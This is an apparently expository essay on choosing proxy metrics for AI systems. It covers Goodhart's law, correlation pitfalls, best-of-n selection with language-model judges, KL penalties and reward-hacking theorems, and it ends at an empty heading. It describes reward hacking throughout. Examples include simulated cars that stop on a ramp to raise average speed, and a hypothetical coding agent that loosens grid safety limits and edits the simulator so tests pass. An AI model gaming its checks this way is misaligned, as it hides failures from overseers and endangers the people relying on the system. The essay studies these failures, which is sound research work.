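# Choosing closely correlated proxy metrics for AI systems

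## What a proxy is and what it means for one to be tight

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a designer uses in place of the goal, which is whatever the designer wants from the system, whether or not anyone can measure it. Designers use proxies to train AI systems, choose between them, and check them before release. They often hear that they should choose the proxy that correlates most tightly with the goal. This advice is decent, but it covers less than people tend to assume, and a tighter proxy usually has drawbacks.

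Suppose a shop runs a customer-service chatbot built on a large language model. The goal is for its replies to solve customers' problems, but nobody has time to check thousands of replies a day. For each question, the chatbot writes four drafts, a second language model scores each one from 0 to 100, and the customer gets the highest-scoring draft. The score is a proxy for whether the reply solves the customer's problem. Engineers call the second model a judge and the procedure best-of-n selection (n is 4 here).

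Optimisation pressure is how hard a process selects or trains for a high proxy score. Generating a single draft and using it applies no pressure. Choosing the highest-scoring of four drafts applies a little, choosing from four hundred applies much more, and retraining the chatbot for weeks to write whatever scores well applies even more. Suppose the judge overrates replies that promise a refund, whether or not the shop gives refunds. Such a reply may rarely appear among four drafts, but four hundred will probably include one, and it will get the highest score.

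### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy in the United Kingdom that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was discussing audits of British universities in 1997 and drew on an earlier phrasing by Keith Hoskin.

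Goodhart's wording allows for degrees of pressure on a measure, while Strathern's only distinguishes measures that are targets from those that aren't. This difference matters when choosing a proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, likewise tie the importance of the problem to the amount of power that goes into optimising the proxy, which is why they think it is especially serious for AI. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns regularities that are real rather than flukes, but that depend on the institutions of the period the data come from. So showing that a correlation is genuine doesn't show that it will hold once the proxy is in use.

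A Goodhart failure, then, is a case in which pushing the proxy up stops improving the goal or makes it worse.

### Correlation, and the cases behind it

People usually express tightness as Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. Take a set of cases, say a thousand chatbot replies, and give each one a proxy score x (the judge's mark) and a goal score y (an expert's verdict on whether the reply solved the problem). Then

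$$r = \frac{\sum a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum a_i^2 \, \sum b_i^2}}, \qquad a_i = x_i - \bar{x}, \quad b_i = y_i - \bar{y}$$

where x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. A reply that lies above both averages, or below both, adds to the sum on top; a reply above one and below the other subtracts from it. The bottom rescales the result so that r always falls between −1 and 1. At 1 the points lie on a rising straight line, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation at all. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of language-model judges with human graders, labels anything from 0.80 up "very strong" and 0.30 to 0.59 "moderate", though such labels are only conventions.

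A rank correlation uses the order of the scores and ignores their size. Spearman's coefficient is r computed on each score's place in the ranking instead of the score itself. If four drafts get marks of 60, 70, 80 and 90, and their real worth is 1, 2, 3 and 10, Spearman's coefficient is 1 because the marks put the drafts in the right order, while Pearson's is about 0.89 because the points don't lie on a line. The order is enough for a shop that only sends the top draft.

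Pearson and Spearman correlations often come out close together. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small judges with human ratings and found a Pearson correlation of 0.275 and a Spearman correlation of 0.258 for one (LLaMA-3-8B), and 0.340 and 0.303 for the other (Qwen2.5-7B). The 95% confidence interval around the 0.340 ran from 0.178 to 0.491, so the second decimal place means very little. The LLaMA judge also scored answers 23 points higher than people did on average, which neither coefficient reflects, because adding a constant to every score leaves both unchanged. That is harmless when picking the best of four drafts, but it would be a problem for a shop that sent any reply scoring above 70. The two judges also correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either did with people, so agreement between two proxies is poor evidence that either is close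 to the goal.

Both coefficients describe only the set of ordinary cases or behaviour on which someone measured them. This set is the reference distribution, and the same proxy and goal can have a very different correlation on another set.

Machine translation researchers have spent years comparing automatic scores with human ratings. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reanalyzed the results of a 2019 competition. BLEU, a score that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one, had a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings across eleven English–Kazakh systems, but 0.58 without two outliers. On English–German, the correlation for another metric, YiSi-2, fell from 0.92 to −0.01 without two of the 22 systems. Almost any metric can tell a very bad system from the rest, so including one can produce a high correlation even when the metric doesn't track human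 ratings among the other systems.

Earlier analysts of the same competition had noticed that for some language pairs, the correlation between metrics and human judgments fell to zero or below among the four best systems. Mathur and colleagues doubt that this shows the metrics fail on good translations, because a correlation over four points is mostly chance. On German–English, for example, BLEU correlated perfectly with human judgments over the systems ranked second to fifth and perfectly negatively over the top four.

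The correlation also depends on whether a case is a single answer or a whole system. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a question-answering test, a language-model judge's average scores for each system correlated with people's at above 0.95 in most conditions. On individual answers, the correlation for metrics of this type was only about 0.6 to 0.8.

The closest match to the shop's chatbot is a study by Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, in which GPT-5 marked four candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its marks correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and these differences between prompts made up 74% of the variation in the judge's marks and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. They don't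 help anyone choose between four answers to the same prompt. Choosing by the judge's marks achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect selector would have made over picking at random. A shop in this position would most likely see the 0.47 in a report, but the relevant tightness is 0.27.

When a designer trains a system on a proxy, rather than only selecting with it, the set of cases changes during training. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) account for this in *Correlated Proxies*, where a reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. A policy is a system's rule for choosing actions, and the base policy is some ordinary behaviour to start from. The definition deliberately allows proxy and goal to differ by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust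 Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that intensive optimisation might exploit these situations. For example, a correlation of 0.9 over ordinary replies doesn't limit how bad a reply can be if no ordinary chatbot would have written it.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The advice about tighter correlation appears in a taxonomy by Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, who split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. He and Manheim later wrote them out more formally. Researchers still use the taxonomy. For example, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the four mechanisms to survey how language-model evaluations go wrong. Garrabrant and his readers illustrated the mechanisms with basketball. Height correlates with basketball ability and directly contributes to it, so a scout who recruits by height is using a fairly good proxy.

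Regressional failure comes from noise. The proxy can be written as the goal plus an error, M = G + ε. Choosing the case with the highest M favours a high G but also a large positive ε, so the chosen case will usually be worse than its score suggests. Height, for example, is an inexact proxy for basketball ability. A random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play well but not make the NBA, while the best player in the world at the time, judging by the league's most-valuable-player award, was 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m). Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no one can avoid this problem with an inexact measure. Garrabrant also calls it by far the most benign of the four kinds of failure, because the tallest candidate is still the best bet on average. Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme gaps between proxy and goal are much more common than under a normal distribution, can make even that untrue.

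Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m), is the extremal case. He owed his height to a pituitary disorder, wore leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet. The correlation that held among ordinary people didn't extend to him. Garrabrant gives a small mathematical version. Suppose the proxy and the goal are correlated normal variables with average zero, and only points inside a large circle around the origin are possible. We draw some points and keep the one with the highest proxy value. At first, drawing more points improves both the proxy and the goal. With enough draws, though, the chosen point approaches the spot on the circle's edge where the proxy is highest, and there the goal is back to its average of zero. This happens whatever the correlation, though a tighter one makes points near that spot rarer, so it takes more draws to get there.

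Causal failure comes from intervening on the proxy. A hypothetical early college team notices that tall people play well and buys high-heeled shoes for everyone, which makes the players taller but also slower and more prone to foot injuries. Selecting tall players instead would have avoided this problem. The shop could make the same mistake if its most careful replies happened to be long and it told the chatbot to write longer ones.

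Adversarial failure occurs when someone else has a different aim. Aspiring professional basketball players exaggerate their height because they know scouts look at it. One Stanford player told his college's press officer that he wanted to be seven feet tall, and that became his listed height. A contractor whose pay depends on the judge's marks would have similar reasons to study the judge.

Garrabrant suggests different remedies for each kind of failure, and recommends choosing "proxies more tightly correlated with your goal" only for the regressional kind. He suggests handling extremal failure by choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it leads to conditions very different from those in which the relation between proxy and goal was learned. For causal failure, he advises selecting by the proxy without intervening on it, or checking that the proxy causes the goal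 before intervening. He says researchers understand very little about adversarial failure, but that keeping the proxy secret may work against opponents of limited intelligence.

The familiar advice was therefore first offered as a treatment for the mildest of the four problems. One reply, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, denies that the regressional kind is Goodhart's law at all. The objection has some merit. When the tallest recruit turns out to be merely good, height and ability still correlate exactly as they did before, and anyone who knew the correlation could have predicted the disappointment. A tighter proxy reduces that disappointment, and in many everyday selection problems nothing else is going wrong. But it is not guaranteed to help when the system is moving into unfamiliar cases, or when someone is trying to raise the score itself.

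### Measurability

A tighter proxy must also be measurable enough to use. Measurability is how cheaply, quickly and precisely people can observe a quantity, and in how many cases.

In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, expert grading was both expensive and noisy. Experts in the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and each comparison took them over an hour on average. An automated grader was faster and cheaper and agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. If every expert has the same independent chance of error on a two-way choice, 71% agreement implies that even a flawless grader would match a single expert only about 82% of the time.

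The shop example shows the problems of delay and coverage. Whether a customer comes back within a month with the same complaint is probably a tighter proxy for a solved problem than any judge's score. But the shop has to wait a month for the result, and gets it only for the draft it sent, not for the three it discarded. The shop therefore can't use this proxy to choose among drafts, although it could use it to check the judge. The proxy is also noisy, since some customers whose problems weren't solved buy elsewhere instead of complaining again.

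This pattern is common because the part of the goal that an easily measured proxy leaves out tends to be hard to observe. Closing the gap means paying for expert time, waiting for consequences, or relying on the few cases where the outcome is visible. But some gaps come from a clumsy measuring method, and a better method can then make the proxy much tighter with modest extra effort. Landesberg's judge used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the comparisons within a prompt ended in ties. When he asked the same model which of two responses was better, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement it captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2% (the sample included some very easy pairs, which make both figures look better). Comparing pairs takes more judgments, since four responses need only four scores but make six pairs, and the gains did not hold up in every stricter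 test with four responses and a limited budget.

A loose but cheap proxy can be more useful for comparing systems than its correlation on single cases suggests, because it can score thousands of cases and random errors largely cancel in an average. This is probably part of why the judge in *CUS-QA* was much better at ranking systems than at grading answers. With a fixed budget, a shop comparing two chatbots may therefore learn more from ten thousand rough scores than from twenty expert verdicts. But averaging cancels only the errors that vary from case to case. If a judge consistently overrates replies that promise refunds, scoring more replies won't remove that bias.

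## How tight a proxy must be when selection is strong

### Choosing the best of many candidates

How much a shop gains by sending the highest-scoring draft depends on the number of drafts and how closely the judge's score tracks the goal. The simplest case has an exact formula.

Measure the proxy and the goal in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose they are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve, and the average goal value at any given proxy score lies on a straight line whose slope is the correlation, r. We can write

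$$\text{goal} = r \times \text{proxy} + \text{noise}$$

where the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with the proxy score. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate raises the first term and leaves the noise at zero on average. So the expected goal value of the best-scoring of n candidates is

$$r \times m_n$$

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000.

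A perfect proxy would yield an improvement of mₙ, so a proxy with correlation r yields a fraction r of that improvement. This roughly matches the result for Landesberg's judge, whose correlation among responses to the same prompt was 0.27. The formula predicts 27% of the possible improvement, and the judge achieved 21%.

The formula also lets us compare a tight, expensive proxy with a loose, cheap one. In a hypothetical example, the shop could get an expert's mark (r = 0.9) on 100 drafts or, for the same money, an automated score on 10,000. The expert's marks yield a draft about 2.26 standard deviations better than average. The automated score yields 1.93 if its correlation is 0.5, and 2.70 if its correlation is 0.7. The two options do equally well when the automated score's correlation is about 0.59.

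A cheap proxy can be the better choice if its correlation is moderate, but choosing from more drafts doesn't make up for a very weak correlation. At a correlation of 0.27, choosing from 10,000 drafts yields 1.04 standard deviations, about the same as a flawless judge choosing from four. The comparison also leaves out the cost of going from 100 drafts to 10,000. A looser proxy also gives less predictable results, because the standard deviation of the noise is 0.87 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.9. This unpredictability matters more for a single large decision than for thousands of small ones.

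Under these assumptions, selecting from more candidates always improves the expected result, as long as the correlation is positive. But this relies on the relationship staying linear out to the most extreme scores.

### How the shape of the error changes the answer

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens when the line doesn't continue. They write the proxy as the goal plus an error, and assume that the error is independent of the goal. Their noise ratio, ε, is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal, and it follows directly from the correlation:

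$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{r^2} - 1}$$

A correlation of 0.9 gives a noise ratio of 0.48, and a correlation of 0.99 gives 0.14.

They then keep only the candidates with the highest proxy scores, say the top 1%, and look at the correlation between proxy and goal within that group. They call a correlation close to zero a weak Goodhart's law, because selecting harder is useless, and a negative correlation a strong Goodhart's law, because selecting harder does harm.

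Which of these happens depends on how common very large errors are. If there is a cutoff on the proxy score, a poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to pass it. The result then depends on how far above the cutoff the poor candidate scores.

With normal errors, an error large enough to get a poor candidate past the cutoff is usually only just large enough. Poor candidates that pass therefore tend to score just above the cutoff, and raising it removes them. With exponential errors, the average margin above the cutoff is the same however large an error the candidate needed. Once the cutoff is above the best possible goal value, good and poor candidates that pass have the same average score, so the proxy no longer separates them. With power-law errors, the margin grows in proportion to the error needed, so poor candidates that pass score higher on average than good ones, and raising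 the cutoff favours them.

The table below works through an example in which the correlation is 0.9 in every column. The goal takes all values between 0 and 1 equally often, so choosing at random gives an average of 0.50. In the power-law column, the chance of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^2.5. (These figures are also an illustration, and don't come from the paper.)

| Candidates kept | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, exponential error | Average goal, power-law error |
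|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Top 10% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

The shape of the error hardly matters when selection is mild, and the power-law proxy does slightly better than the other two, but the shape matters a great deal when selection is strong. With power-law error, the average eventually falls back to 0.50, the same as with no selection. A designer couldn't detect this difference from the correlation alone, because it is 0.9 in all three cases.

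El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the share of candidates selected should be no smaller than the noise ratio. By this rule, one should select at least roughly the top half of candidates when the correlation is 0.9, and at least the top 14% when it is 0.99. Selecting only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Below a correlation of about 0.71, the noise ratio is greater than 1, so the rule would allow no selection.

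The rule applies when the goal has an upper bound and the error is exponential or follows a power law. For normal errors, their analysis gives a far looser limit of roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), which is the top 12% of candidates for a correlation of 0.9 and about one candidate in 50 billion for 0.99. The average goal value keeps rising even beyond this limit. The correlation within the selected group shrinks towards zero mainly because the selected candidates' scores are so close together.

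The rule also looks too strict in the cases it is meant for. In the table's power-law column, selecting around the top 10% works best, and even selecting the top 1% does better than selecting the top half. One reason is that the paper uses a variance of 1 for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, when the correct value is 1/12. With the correct variance, the exponential case levels off at about the top 14% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 4% for 0.99, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.9994. So the rule's exact thresholds aren't very reliable, but very narrow selection can still require an extremely tight proxy if large errors are common enough.

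The goal's distribution matters too. Suppose a few candidates are far better than the rest, so that the goal also follows a power law. If extreme goal values are more common than extreme errors, most of the highest scores belong to exceptional candidates, and the proxy gets better as selection gets stronger. If extreme errors are more common, the strong Goodhart's law still sets in, but perhaps only under much stronger selection. In one example with a noise ratio of 1/256, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that it sets in only when about one candidate in four million is selected.

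The paper also includes a simulation in which a proxy fails despite a correlation of 0.8. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards content the user has already seen. The designer tests 100,000 versions of the algorithm on a simulated user whose preferences drift more slowly than the real user's. The version with the highest test score, 61,099, gives the real user a satisfaction score of only 986, while the best version would have given 56,539.

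This striking result depends heavily on the scoring formula, and the paper doesn't treat it as strong evidence about real systems. A recommendation that exactly matches the user's taste is worth 100,000 points, while one that misses by 0.1 is worth about 100. A few near-perfect matches therefore make up most of the total, and a small mistake about the user can eliminate them.

### Keeping a trained system close to where it started

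Designers who train a system on a proxy, instead of only selecting with it, often try to limit the damage by penalising large changes in behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score another model's outputs. They then train a language model to get high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

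$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives output x, and P(x) is the probability that the new model does. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that penalizing divergence from the original model can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. If the original model's scores have a heavy tail, then for any average score, however high, some new model achieves it with a divergence as close to zero as you like.

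A new model can raise its average score while staying close to the original model by very occasionally producing an enormous score. Suppose the original model's replies score above t with probability 1/t³, so that one in a billion scores above 1,000. If one in a thousand of the new model's replies scored above 1,000, and it otherwise behaved exactly as before, its average score would rise by about 1.5, with a divergence of only 0.013 nats. If instead one in a million scored above a million, the average would rise by the same 1.5, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.013 nats could raise the average by at most 0.16.

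If those huge scores come from error, the proxy rises while the goal stays where it was, since the model has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart," although the system is not necessarily worse than the original model, just no better. They also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, relaxing the penalty makes the expected goal value grow without limit, provided the goal itself has no upper limit.

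The heavy-tailed result shows that bad models with a small penalty exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that when developers simply subtract the penalty from the reward, the score and the divergence will more likely grow together, which may still improve the goal. They are more worried about setups that hold the divergence at a fixed level. Capping the reward would rule out this exploit, but a stock-trading system with a capped reward, for example, would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

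Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy tails. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and gave Starling another 16,000 sequences that a chat model had written. The small model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the chat model's text both looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random text were less clear, because one plot had an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

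Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also used an attack method to search for text with unusually high scores. The best text they found was so unlike the chat model's normal output that getting the model to produce it 1% of the time would take about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. Keeping only the top-scoring reply out of about 600,000 would produce the same divergence.

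This is decent evidence that the trick wouldn't have worked on those two models, but it may not hold for others, and the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it. If they are, something else must explain why training against reward models has continued past the point where it helped and made outputs measurably worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent of the goal.

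### When the error depends on the output

The weakest assumption in these models is independence, which means that a bad reply is no more likely than a good one to get an inflated score. The shop's judge breaks this assumption when it overrates replies that promise refunds the shop doesn't give.

Weaker versions of the assumption don't help much. For example, it is not enough for the errors to be light-tailed and to average zero at every level of the goal. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the goal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates within one standard deviation of the average have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the proxy measures all other candidates perfectly. Among candidates that score above 4, those with noisy errors outnumber those whose goal value is really above 4 by more than 500 to 1. The average goal value of these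 high scorers is about 0.3, compared with about 1.0 if all candidates had the same noisy errors.

So measuring the best candidates more accurately makes selection worse here, because they lose the lucky errors that ordinary candidates still get. It would also raise the overall correlation, so a designer following the usual advice would choose this proxy over the uniformly noisy one.

Strong selection can be harmful when a proxy's errors depend on the goal, whereas independent errors can at worst make selection pointless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but very large errors are most common among the worst candidates. As selection gets stronger, the average goal value falls without limit.

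*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a much smaller example, in which a language model has three possible outputs for a given prompt. The goal is the probability that an output is acceptable. The reward is 0.6 times the goal plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that happened to earn approval in the training data.

| Output | How often the model gives it | Goal | Spurious feature | Reward |
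|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Gans notes that the reward and the goal have a positive relationship in the model's ordinary output. We can compute how strong it is. Weighting each output by how often it appears, the average goal is 0.743 and the average reward is 0.552. The covariance is 0.00967, and the standard deviations are 0.156 for the goal and 0.0704 for the reward. So

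$$r = \frac{0.00967}{0.156 \times 0.0704} \approx 0.88$$

The output with the highest reward is C, the worst of the three, even though most people would call this proxy very tight. C barely lowers the correlation because it makes up only 2% of the cases.

Suppose the shop's chatbot worked like this and the shop sent the draft with the highest reward. With four drafts, the average goal value would be 0.84, clearly better than 0.743, because C rarely turns up and the reward usually selects A over B. With 19 drafts, the result would be slightly worse than choosing at random. With 100 drafts, the average would fall to 0.47, and with several hundred, the customer would nearly always get C.

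Training on the reward has the same problem. With a strong KL penalty, the model mostly shifts from B to A, and the average goal value can reach about 0.86. Gans shows that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the model ends up giving C every time. When the objective may change, he generally favours applying preferences after training, for instance by selecting among a model's outputs. That wouldn't help here, because the score itself is faulty.

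If C appeared only 0.2% of the time and A and B split the rest equally, the correlation would rise to about 0.99, and the shop could use around 180 drafts, instead of 19, before it did worse than chance. The tighter correlation lets a designer apply more selection pressure in this case, but C still has the highest reward, so the shop will still pick it if it uses enough drafts.

### Can any proxy be safe under unlimited pressure?

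Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy rules out this kind of reversal altogether. They call a proxy and a goal unhackable if no switch from one policy to another raises the expected proxy while lowering the expected goal. It turns out that this is nearly impossible to achieve. If a system can choose freely among all policies, including ones that act at random with any probabilities, then an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the goal does or give every policy the same score. (The only exception is a goal that itself values every policy equally.)

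Even a very tight proxy fails this test. Suppose a system has three possible behaviours, with goal values of 10, 5 and 0 and proxy scores of 10, 6 and 0. The proxy ranks them correctly, and its correlation with the goal is 0.99. But the system can also mix behaviours. If it chooses the best behaviour 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time, its expected goal value and expected proxy score are both 5.5. Switching entirely to the middle behaviour raises the proxy score to 6 but lowers the goal value to 5.

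The general argument is similar. The expected value of a reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation. If two rewards weight these frequencies in ways that rank policies differently, some small change in the frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other. A system that can adjust its behaviour freely can always make such a change from some starting policy. If it can choose only from a finite list of policies, the theorem no longer applies, and useful proxies that don't match the goal exactly can be unhackable. In the example, the proxy is unhackable if the system can't mix.

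I don't think this result by itself should worry designers very much. In the example, the harmful switch loses half a point, and a system that fully maximised the proxy would still choose the best behaviour. Unhackability is a yes-or-no property that doesn't account for how large the loss is or whether training would lead to it. The theorem does mean that a very tight but imperfect proxy can't rule out changes in behaviour that raise the proxy score while lowering performance on the true goal. Weaker guarantees are still possible, such as the bound Laidlaw and colleagues derive from the correlation and the distance a trained policy moves from its base policy.

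*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a highly capable agent that knows its environment and chooses whatever policy maximises a fixed proxy. The proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The paper measures tightness by how many bits of information the proxy contains about the designer's true preferences, rather than by correlation.

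Their definition of catastrophe depends on two baselines. The first is the result of a policy with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot running an untrained neural network would probably fall over, which is useless but does little harm. The second is the result of an extremely capable agent maximising an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. Such an agent might rearrange the world to suit that objective, which they argue would usually be far worse than a robot falling over. They set a safety threshold between the two baselines and call any performance below it catastrophic.

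They then prove a lower bound on the information that a safe proxy needs:

$$\text{bits} \geq \frac{1}{p} \times D$$

Here p is the attainability of the most easily attained outcome, meaning the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. D is larger when the safety threshold is far above what an unrelated objective would achieve.

Dividing by p accounts for the designer not knowing in advance which outcomes will be possible. If the proxy gives a high score to only one safe outcome, that outcome may turn out to be unattainable, and the agent will then pursue the highest-scoring outcome that is left. To cover these contingencies, the proxy must score roughly 1/p outcomes correctly.

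Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. A designer who spotted this problem could patch the proxy, but there may be far too many such problems to list in advance.

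The bound can be much smaller than they suggest, because D reflects how rare safe outcomes are, not how long a full description of one would be. They suggest that describing a single outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. If the safety threshold is 0.5 on their scale, the unrelated objective contributes 0.001 to the formula, and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits. The bound is then about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is hardly prohibitive. For the bound to reach terabytes, safe outcomes would have to be far rarer than in this example, or the chance of attaining any particular outcome far lower.

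The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. This is a very strong assumption, since a person who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next one too. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups with the same value, but knowing one group's value still doesn't help predict another's. They argue that the requirement would remain huge, because a whole group of similar outcomes may be about as hard to attain as any one of them. This argument seems less convincing for broad groups, such as all the ways of keeping the grid running. The results also assume that the designer can't update the proxy after the agent starts learning about its environment, and Marklund and colleagues suggest updating it continually to reduce the risk.

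Limiting the agent's capability can also help. Marklund and colleagues replace the fully capable agent with one that incurs a KL penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. They prove what they call "Goldilocks' Law": however few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy within that limit gives better results than the uninformed baseline under some limited amount of optimisation pressure. The only condition is that those uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out, so that choosing between them matters.

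Gans's three outputs follow the same pattern, since the flawed reward helps a shop that chooses from four drafts and harms one that chooses from a hundred. But the theorem only shows that a suitable proxy exists for each budget. It doesn't show that every loose proxy is useful under light pressure, and a proxy that tends to fall when the goal rises would do harm from the start. A designer also can't use the theorem to work out how much pressure a particular proxy can withstand.

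## Simulated traffic, epidemic and diabetes control

To learn how much optimization a proxy can withstand, a designer has to optimize it and measure what happens to the goal. This is usually hard, because the designer adopted the proxy because the goal was hard to measure. A simulator avoids this problem because researchers can define both the proxy and the goal, train a system on the proxy alone, and then check its score on the goal.

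### Nine proxies in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic study of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulators to train reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn reward.

In the traffic simulator, the agent controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. The epidemic simulator models a population based on data from Austin, Texas. The agent sees each day's COVID-19 test results and raises, lowers or maintains the level of restrictions. In the diabetes simulator, the agent reads a patient's glucose levels every five minutes and decides how much insulin to give. The fourth simulator is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river.

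Pan and colleagues gave the agents nine flawed proxies of three kinds. A misweighted proxy has the right components but weights them wrongly. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to represent the goal, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with a scope error covers too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

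| Simulator | What is wrong with the proxy | Kind | Did the goal score fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | Misweighting | No |
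| Epidemic | Leaves out political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

The main source of optimisation pressure was the size of the agent's neural network, which the researchers varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks generally got higher proxy scores. In five of the nine cases they also got lower goal scores, and in four of those the drop came suddenly at a certain size. Only one of the four misweighted proxies failed, compared with three of the four ontological ones. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but it makes sense that a proxy with the right components would be safer than one that replaces or omits a component.

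The results in the table also depend on the kind of optimization pressure. Pan and colleagues list the misweighted Riverraid proxy as harmless, but when they trained an agent on it for longer, the goal score rose and then fell.

### Cars that stop merging

The clearest failure occurs where a ramp joins a highway. The goal is to keep commutes short and acceleration gentle, and the proxy replaces commuting time with average speed. Agents with small networks learn to merge the autonomous cars onto the highway, which slows the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stop the cars on the ramp so that they never merge. The highway traffic then flows freely, and average speed rises even though the people in the stopped cars can't complete their commutes.

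Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and everyone slows to 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If it stops and the others drive at 25, the average is 23.75. A stopped car can only add a zero to the average speed, so the proxy limits how much one car can matter. The goal has no such limit, because the car's commute gets longer for as long as it stays there.

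A designer who tested this proxy with a small network would have found nothing wrong. The larger networks learned a qualitatively different strategy, so extrapolating from the small networks' scores would have given little warning.

Some of the other failures are more debatable. In the epidemic simulator, the larger network imposed restrictions sooner, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Many people would call this good policy, but Pan and colleagues count it as a failure because their goal includes political cost, and early restrictions may be unpopular when there are few visible signs of infection.

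In their similar diabetes case, the proxy is a measure of health risk, and the goal is to minimize the expected cost to a patient who can't easily afford treatment, at $1,350 for an emergency-room visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. The larger network reduced the risk but used so much insulin that the total cost rose. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with the roles roughly reversed: health was the goal, and the proxy put more weight on saving money. That is a more natural example of a Goodhart failure, and the result was far worse for the patient.

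### Whether correlation predicted the failures

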